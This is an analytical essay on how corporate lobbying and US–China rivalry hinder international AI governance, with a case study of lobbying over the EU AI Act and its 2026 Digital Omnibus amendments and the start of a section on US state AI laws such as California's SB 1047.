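# Incumbent lobbying and great-power rivalry as obstacles to international AI governance

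## How company lobbying and state rivalry can block an agreement

International AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits of cooperation on artificial intelligence that bind or guide more than one state, from treaties to hotlines for reporting accidents. An agreement between governments could set the safety tests that companies must run on new AI models before release, require governments to warn one another of serious incidents, or limit compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Limiting compute would require rules for advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. These appeal to negotiators because inspectors can go and look at them. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes this point in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, and proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the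 world. Governments are far from creating such an agency. Since 2023 they have held dialogues and signed declarations, but have made few binding commitments.

An effective agreement would need the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models, and a limit that left either country out would mostly shift the work there. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations advisory body's survey of prominent schemes for governing AI internationally, which found that the seven rich countries of the G7, a group that does not include China, belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred other states belonged to none. An agreement would also need the cooperation of a handful of companies, because they know what their models can do and would have to carry out whatever governments agreed. Universities released most machine-learning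 models in 2014, but by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Chesterman argues that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. That could be true for two separate reasons. Companies may lobby against rules that would cost them money, and rival governments may refuse limits that could help the other side.

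### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

Lobbying is paid or organised effort to influence lawmakers and officials, for example through meetings, drafted amendments and replies to official consultations. A safety rule might cost five AI companies $200 million each and give 330 million people a benefit worth about $15 each. (These numbers, like the payoffs and scales in later examples, are illustrative.) The companies would lose $1 billion in total and the public would gain almost $5 billion, so the rule would be clearly worth having.

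The rule may still fail. Suppose a $10 million campaign cuts its chance of passing by ten percentage points. If that is worth $20 million on average to a single company, the company would gain even by funding the whole campaign alone, and with only four other companies involved, they can probably share the cost. A citizen with $15 at stake would lose more than that in the evening it takes to read the bill. Citizens who do nothing also get the $15 if other people win the fight, so they are tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

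In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson concluded that a compact group of producers will organise better than a scattered public. George Stigler adopted this conclusion, as ProMarket (2021) recounts, and his *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) used it to explain where regulation comes from. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He argued that legislators left it alone because people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards won't give enough support to keep an opponent of them in office, while every industry that loses its favour will work hard to elect someone else. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argued that they wanted a quota because new refiners would have entered the industry to share the cash. He hypothesised more broadly that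 any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his confident prose suggested. His best test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. These three factors explain about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railways and farmers influencing legislatures, but the regression includes no measure of lobbying itself, only of its supposed results.

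In Stigler's work on occupational licences, vets were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they won licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock. Organised interests do best when no other organised interest opposes them. AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies do not always want the same thing, so they may end up on opposite sides of an agreement.

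### What counts as capture

Scholars now give "regulatory capture" a narrower meaning than any business success in politics, which is how people often use the phrase. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This excludes bad policies that officials arrived at by themselves and good policies that companies asked for.

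In the earlier example, a rule costs five firms $200 million each. If their campaign defeats the rule and its $5 billion benefit was real, that is capture. If the legislature drops the rule because a court has struck down a similar law, it is not capture, even if the companies welcome the result. If the companies' engineers show officials that the required safety test does not detect the danger, the benefit was not real and the lobbying did some good. Wei and colleagues stress this last possibility because AI regulators badly need technical knowledge and the firms hold much of it.

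The test covers cases where companies have lobbied for weak rules or none. It also covers strict rules that shut out newcomers, the kind Stigler had in mind. If a licence cost every AI developer $50 million a year, an incumbent (an established company whose market position a new rule could damage or protect) could absorb the cost, but a start-up with twenty staff would close. This could happen without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American regulators require proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer. Both had respectable purposes, but they also imposed high fixed costs that large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks left the market after Dodd-Frank. Chesterman suspects that the biggest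 AI companies call for regulation partly hoping for a similar effect, though most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak.

Regulatory capture is much harder to prove than to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say an accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because almost any rule benefits somebody. As a cautionary example, they cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission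 because the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, though it shows only what Olney, an interested party, expected to happen.

Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high bar will miss some real cases of capture. They prefer this to finding capture where there is none, partly because a diagnosis of capture tends to prompt calls to abolish the rule. They think capture comes in degrees. When it is weak, industry influence has made a regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Only when capture is strong would the public be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. This matters for AI because companies have themselves alleged capture when opposing rules they dislike, and Wei and colleagues doubt that all of them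 are sincere.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Lobbying cannot explain why two governments that would both gain from an agreement might still refuse it. The classic answer is in Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a defence of the realist school of international relations. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to ask whether a partner will turn today's larger gain into tomorrow's greater power. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains: how much a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to how much it gains in itself. Grieco expressed it in a formula:

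U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is the rival's payoff, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. U is the value the state puts on the outcome. If k is 0, the state considers only its own payoff. If k is 1, each unit of the rival's lead subtracts one unit from U, and each unit of the state's own lead adds one. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

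Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

| Outcome for one state | V | W | U | U if k = 0 | U if k = 0.2 | U if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3k | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
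| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 3 | −3k | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

When k is 0, each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do, since restraint yields 4 rather than 3 if the other restrains, and racing yields 2 rather than 0 if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states prefer joint restraint, and only doubt about the other can keep them from it. Racing alone yields 3 + 3k, which exceeds 4 once k is above 1/3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so both states race and get 2 each, although both would still prefer the 4 from joint restraint. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the technology or the material payoffs.

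Rivalry makes agreement harder well before that point. Under the same payoffs, a state that is unsure what the other will do should restrain itself only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is at least 2/3 + k. It needs to be two-thirds confident when k is 0, 87 per cent confident when k is 0.2, and certain when k is 1/3. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can supply that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need some penalty for cheating, because racing is the better choice even against a partner who is sure to restrain itself.

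When states deal with each other repeatedly, one that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews the theory that cooperation can survive among patient players who detect and punish violations well enough, which means that slow detection undermines cooperation. Dasdan is still pessimistic about AI. The governance of transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons on an index Dasdan built to compare coordination problems, but the index is a rule of thumb that rests on Dasdan's judgement of how severe each condition is. The formal argument is also conditional, holding that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does better by racing whatever the others do. In the table, the result depends on whether k is nearer 0.3 or 0.4, and nobody has measured k for Washington or Beijing.

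Grieco may have been too pessimistic about cooperation. He wrote that a state will reject an arrangement that brings it large gains if its partner would gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula does not support this claim. Suppose a state expects 25 units from a deal and its partner expects 60. If k, the weight the state gives to the gap in gains, is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is above zero, the state accepts a deal that Grieco wrote it would refuse. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored the status quo. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally who gains more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement worth 4 to one state and 6 to its rival. The state with the smaller share values the agreement at 4 − 2k, which for any k below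 1 is more than the value of a race worth 2 to each. How bad states expect a race to be may therefore matter as much as which of them would gain more from an agreement.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how widely the problem applies. Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal had each modelled conditions under which relative gains matter more or less. Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons states worry about gaps in gains. For AI, it seems safest to treat k, a state's sensitivity to those gaps, as varying with the subject of the talks. It is presumably high for chips that might guide weapons and low for an incident hotline.

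### How the two obstacles combine

The two-level game, an idea Putnam (1988) set out in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, connects companies' lobbying at home with governments' bargaining abroad. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, government agencies and interest groups at home, who must accept the resulting deal. Putnam called the range of agreements that would win approval at home in a yes-or-no vote the leader's win-set. A deal is possible only where the win-sets of both sides overlap. Approval need not be democratic. In 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. By the same reasoning, China's leaders have ministries and a party to satisfy, just as an American president has a Senate in which 34 of 100 members can block a treaty.

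On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, state A might be able to ratify an AI agreement anywhere from 2 to 6, and state B one from 5 to 9, so they could settle between 5 and 6. If companies in state A then lobby its legislators into rejecting anything above 4, the two ranges no longer overlap and no agreement is possible. This can happen even though state B's position has not changed and A's own negotiators may still want the deal as much as before.

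Putnam gave a reason to expect companies to have this kind of power. He applied Olson's logic to diplomacy, arguing that when the burdens of an agreement fall on a few, those few have special influence on ratification. He also argued that a win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, shrinks when people there think failure would do them little harm. Chesterman makes a related point about AI. Governments negotiated the creation of the IAEA while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, and he saw no comparably visceral evidence of AI's destructive potential.

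If milder lobbying lowers A's ceiling only to 5.2, the deal survives but moves towards the lax end that A's companies prefer. A government can benefit from this sort of constraint by telling its partner that the legislature would never accept anything stricter, which is sometimes true. Putnam called it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it could not get the deal through at home, and voluntary defection when it chooses to cheat. He warned that negotiators may present voluntary defection as involuntary, so an outsider can't assume that a government is telling the truth when it blames its legislature or its companies.

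Rivalry can be placed on the same scale. Suppose state B distrusts A and raises its minimum from 5 to 5.5. If A's maximum stays at 6, a deal is still possible between 5.5 and 6. If lobbying instead lowers A's maximum to 5.2 while B's minimum stays at 5, a deal is possible between 5 and 5.2. If both happen, no deal is possible because B's minimum is above A's maximum. Someone who tested each explanation separately would conclude that neither blocks an agreement. The obstacles can also reinforce each other. A company that persuades legislators that a safety rule would give a foreign rival the lead raises k, in Grieco's terms, and avoids the cost of the rule.

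Domestic disagreement can also help an agreement, as it did in Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. Putnam conceded that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit. A company or ministry that favours limits on AI could use foreign pressure in the same way. But division helps only when people at home want different things. When they want the same thing and disagree only about how hard to push for it, as Putnam thought was usual in arms talks, division adds hawks and makes a deal less likely. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne,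 2011) draws on new archival research to challenge Putnam's theory.

### Four questions for each case

A failed negotiation can look much the same from outside whether companies, rival governments or both caused it to fail. Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. What did the companies want? The answer has to name the firms, since chip makers and AI developers may pull in opposite directions, and it should rest on amendments, filings or letters more than on suspicion.
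2. What did the rival states want? A government that opposed a rule before any company objected is poor evidence for the power of lobbying.
3. Could anyone check compliance? If not, a state might refuse an agreement out of plain caution, with no lobbying and very little concern for relative gains.
4. What happened? The outcome includes what governments signed, what they later carried out, and whether the text moved towards the companies' position after they had asked for it.

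## The EU AI Act: lobbying over Europe's rules, 2021–2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed set of binding AI rules shared by more than one state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the Commission's online guide *AI Act*, the law now bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

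The Act also binds foreign companies. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU. An American or Chinese developer must therefore comply or give up its European customers. EU rules can also spread without an international agreement, because legislators elsewhere copy them and companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It gives companies another reason to lobby in Brussels, since weakening a rule there may also lower their costs in other countries.

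### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft assigned duties according to a system's intended use, which worked badly for models with no particular purpose. If a start-up built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, the law had to make either the start-up or OpenAI responsible for the tool's safety, or divide the responsibility between them.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft Act, which TIME obtained and reported on in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and said that requiring labels on such output would be enough. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.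 When TIME published its report, OpenAI's chief executive was publicly calling for AI regulation. The company told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views.

The text moved towards OpenAI's position after OpenAI lobbied, as one would expect if the lobbying worked. But Google and Microsoft had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference by itself. Although OpenAI avoided one kind of regulation, Parliament also wrote new duties for the developers of these models, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material.

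A harder fight came that autumn, when Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. In November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the proposal, developers of general-purpose models would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and face no penalties at first. Parliament wanted binding duties, and the dispute put the whole Act in doubt.

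Two young companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, stood to gain from the joint paper. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he campaigned against strict duties on model developers. Aleph Alpha, which had just raised money from Bosch and SAP, pressed a similar case in Germany. Neither company was an incumbent in the usual sense, and they argued that European newcomers, unlike American giants, could not afford to comply, much as Peltzman had argued about small banks after Dodd-Frank. Ministers in Paris and Berlin also had their own reason to listen, since they wanted European companies that could compete with American ones. That is a concern for relative gains between allies, and it is hard to tell whether the start-ups persuaded their governments or the governments had already decided to back them. In February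 2024, after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The announcement embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was involved in Mistral's lobbying.

The three governments got less than they had asked for. Under the December 2023 deal, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside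 the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed it.

The Commission expected the threshold to catch OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The strictest duties survived, but fell first on two American companies. This looks like a bargain in which Parliament kept its binding rules and France and Germany kept the heaviest ones away from their start-ups, at least for a while. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the threshold as less precise than it looks, arguing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that only a few leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model crosses it.

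### Who signed the code of practice

The Act left the details of these duties to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed it, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories.

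Meta refused the code, which is one way of showing compliance with the law, so it has to show compliance by other means. The split among companies complicates any claim about what "Big Tech" wanted. Most of Meta's American competitors accepted a text that Meta called unworkable, and two European companies that had resisted binding rules in 2023 also accepted it.

### The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law

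On 19 November 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk duties had begun to apply, the European Commission proposed amending the Act through an omnibus, a single bill that amends several laws at once. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) was one half of a larger package, and the other half dealt mainly with data protection.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so negotiators had little time. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act for Parliament, pointed out that the Commission could have moved the date through a separate quick amendment, perhaps in a couple of months. She argued that including the delay in a longer bill put Parliament and the Council under heavy pressure to approve everything else before August. The two institutions had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed over products that already fall under EU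 safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

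The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of sixteen months. AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A company that has put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline may keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stays the same. A later deadline therefore lets more systems avoid the requirements for years.

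Other changes weakened the duties themselves. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support that knowledge. The law narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as one. It removes machinery from the Act's direct scope and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. More medium-sized companies also qualify for simplified paperwork.

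Parliament and the Council also tightened parts of the Act. They added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban covers "nudifier" apps built for the purpose, as well as general tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. It began to apply at the start of December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep these apps off their services.

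Providers of generators already on the market also got less time to mark AI-made content than the Commission had proposed. The new deadline is 2 December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. Whether this makes supervision tougher will depend on the office's staff and its willingness to use these powers, but the largest developers can no longer deal with a lenient national regulator for these systems. Their duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, remained in force.

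### Company demands and the Commission's text

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes the most detailed case that companies shaped the omnibus. Published in January, it compares the Commission's proposed changes with lobbying papers and consultation replies from Google, Meta and Microsoft, and from trade associations with large technology companies among their members, chiefly CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI. The final law came six months later, so the comparison can now include it.

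| Rule | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards appear. Meta: pause the Act | Once standards are ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Public registration of systems whose providers consider them exempt from high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: abolish registration of AI systems. Dot Europe: none for these systems | Abolish it for these systems | Keep it, with less information |
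| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Google and ITI: allow it for all AI, whatever the risk level | Allow it for all risk levels | Allow it for all risk levels, where strictly necessary |

The matches are weak evidence of influence, even though they are close and many of the demands came before the proposal. Industry groups send the Commission long lists of requests. If they make 200 requests and the Commission adopts ten changes that reduce the burden on business, most of the ten would match some request even if no official had read the list. To measure influence, a researcher would also need to count the requests that failed, such as Meta's request to pause the whole Act and DigitalEurope's request to remove registration.

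A match is stronger evidence of influence when the same text would have been less likely without the lobbying. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that companies caused a change. If the matching text had a 90 per cent chance of appearing with their influence and a 60 per cent chance without it, the match should raise the observer's confidence to only 60 per cent. If the chance without their influence was 10 per cent, confidence should rise to 90 per cent.

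By this reasoning the delay is weak evidence of industry influence, because many people without a stake in the technology industry could see that the standards were late. Abolishing registration is better evidence, because it is harder to explain why officials would want that without companies asking for it, although they may just have wanted to cut paperwork. Providers had to enter only nine basic facts about a system, and Caroli could not see why this was so hard or how abolishing it would save European industry. Even Renew Europe, Parliament's liberal group, had raised the matter with the Commission.

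Parliament and the Council then restored the registration duty in a lighter form. The consumer organisation BEUC had asked for this, and opposed the delay, in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If a match between a lobby group's request and the outcome proved influence, BEUC would count as influential too. The lobbying on both sides probably mattered less than the votes of politicians who already disliked the deletion.

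Some comparisons from the data-protection half of the package are less exact. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse, or charge for, requests that people "abuse" for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would help Google, but they differ, and the German government had lobbied for the Commission's version. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves concluded that insurers, more than technology companies, had won the looser rules on automated decisions.

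The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit organisation, invited the companies and associations to answer these allegations. Its *EU* page records no reply from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Companies often ignore such invitations, so their silence proves little. Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and others rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but the rejections the Centre describes concern a later report on a different law, the planned Digital Fairness Act. In a lobbying paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council, Meta complained that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of Europe's digital rules.

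### What the lobbying money can show

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of about a third. Companies declare these amounts themselves in the EU's transparency register. Ten companies and associations accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total, and Meta spent the most, at €10 million, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*.

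LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73 million. It counts only the 23 largest technology spenders, each with a declared budget of at least €1 million, so the lower figure does not mean that spending has halved. The same list shows that the sector's largest budgets have grown by 57.8 per cent since 2020. The figure for finance was €66.75 million. The register is also unreliable. LobbyControl found at least 16 large declarations across all industries that looked implausibly high, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

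These sums cover lobbying on every EU law that affects the companies, including competition rules and social media regulation, not just the omnibus. They show that technology companies could afford to take part in every consultation and meeting, which most of their critics could not. Of the 138 attendees at five Commission workshops on the omnibus, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it would be evidence of capture only if the Commission had changed its position because of what it heard there, and in a way that harmed the public.

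### Counting capture in the news

In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from earlier research and media reports. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common patterns involved "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour.

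The study is a useful catalogue of methods, and it shows that the argument about innovation turns up in coverage of very different events. It does not show how often those methods worked. Newspapers report public statements and disputes more readily than a quiet meeting about the wording of an annex, so the count probably misses some of the most effective lobbying. It may also include a lot of talk that changed nothing, since an executive's warning that a rule will hurt innovation fits the pattern even if legislators pass the rule anyway. Similarly, a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily influenced the people who write the law.

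The 249 instances are better treated as leads for investigating capture than as proof of it, by the standard of Wei and colleagues. A researcher could take one instance and compare what officials intended before they met the company with what they did afterwards. Drafts and meeting notes released under freedom of information laws would help with this more than more articles would.

### Other explanations for the retreat

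The official explanation for the delay, given in the final law, is that both the technical standards and the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act were late. Technical standards tell companies in detail how to meet a legal requirement. Caroli thinks the missing authorities mattered more, because companies can show compliance without standards, but the Act can't be enforced without authorities. On this view, much of the blame belongs to the member states.

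The Commission's proposal still gave companies a reason to slow the standards down, Caroli noted, because the duties would have started earlier if the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by fixing the dates. Late standards also can't explain the whole omnibus. They are a reason to postpone duties that companies do not yet know how to meet, but not to abolish a nine-item registration form.

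The push to cut regulation came from Europe's political leaders and covered much more than AI. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that criticised the AI Act and data protection law. National leaders called for simpler rules that autumn. According to EEAS, the Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. AI companies can hardly have caused all of this, but they were quick to use it. Less than two weeks after Draghi's report, Meta coordinated an open letter under the name "EU needs AI". LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it.

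In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, publicly asked for a two-year pause of the Act's main duties. The machinery exemption probably owes more to manufacturers than to AI developers, because manufacturers would otherwise have had to satisfy two sets of safety rules. The late dispute over product laws also suggests that manufacturers had influence, though not which companies lobbied or which governments listened to them. Blaming only American technology companies overlooks European industry, which is long established in the member states and employs many more people there.

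Pressure from the US government is the hardest cause to separate from company lobbying, because companies asked for it. In February 2025 Meta's Kaplan said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. In autumn 2025 the Commission was still saying it was not considering a pause of the AI Act, Kroet reported, but soon afterwards it proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The timing is consistent with either a concession to Washington or a Commission that had run out of time to finish the standards. Draghi's report and the leaders' call for simpler rules came before Trump returned to office, so American pressure cannot have started the retreat, but it may have made it larger or faster. Putnam described the same mechanism in the case of the Bonn summit,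 where foreign demands strengthened people at home who already wanted the change.

Much of the debate was also framed in terms of international rivalry. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in Paris that Europe was "open for AI and for business", and Meta warned that without a pause the EU might fall behind in the global AI race. Such warnings appeal to officials' concern for relative gains. Difficulty in checking compliance played a smaller part, because the EU can demand documents from companies that sell in its market and fine them. No state can easily do the same to a foreign government that has broken a treaty.

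Industry may also not have won very much. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they move deadlines without repairing the design of the Act. The standards may still be unfinished in December 2027, and a start-up may still not know which safety assessments apply to it. Caroli likewise thought the Commission's proposals would not ease the burden on companies very much, apart from the new freedom to use data. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies from several industries, which called the wider simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated.

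Dissatisfaction is poor evidence that lobbying failed, since a company that got half of what it wanted still has reason to demand the rest. If meeting the high-risk rules costs a company €3 million a year, a sixteen-month delay saves it €4 million, and it can sell an existing system unchanged for even longer. The delay also gives lobbyists time to seek further changes before the duties begin. Civil society groups have objected to the omnibus partly on these grounds. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening safeguards that had not yet taken effect.

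The data-protection half of the package, which is still under negotiation, may be a clearer test of the lobbying explanation, because missing AI Act standards cannot explain it. The Commission proposed letting companies train AI on personal data without first getting people's consent, though people could still opt out. CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a firmer legal basis for such training. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a position that would also open personal data to AI training, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. But governments have a motive independent of American companies' lobbying, because the European developers they hope to promote need data too.

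## United States: lobbying, election money and the fight over state AI laws

The United States has no national equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which limits what it can offer other governments. Most of the leading AI companies are American. If American diplomats promised that these companies would test new models for dangerous abilities or report serious accidents, the federal government would need the legal power to make them do it. Otherwise the promise would depend on the companies' goodwill, and another government would have little reason to restrain its own companies in return. Domestic audits and incident reports would also give American officials evidence of compliance to show a partner that wanted it.

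States have moved faster than Congress on AI regulation. The Constitution forbids them to make treaties, but several of the largest AI developers are headquartered in California and can't easily avoid its laws. Since 2025, much of the fight in Washington has been over preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

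OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and he did so on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

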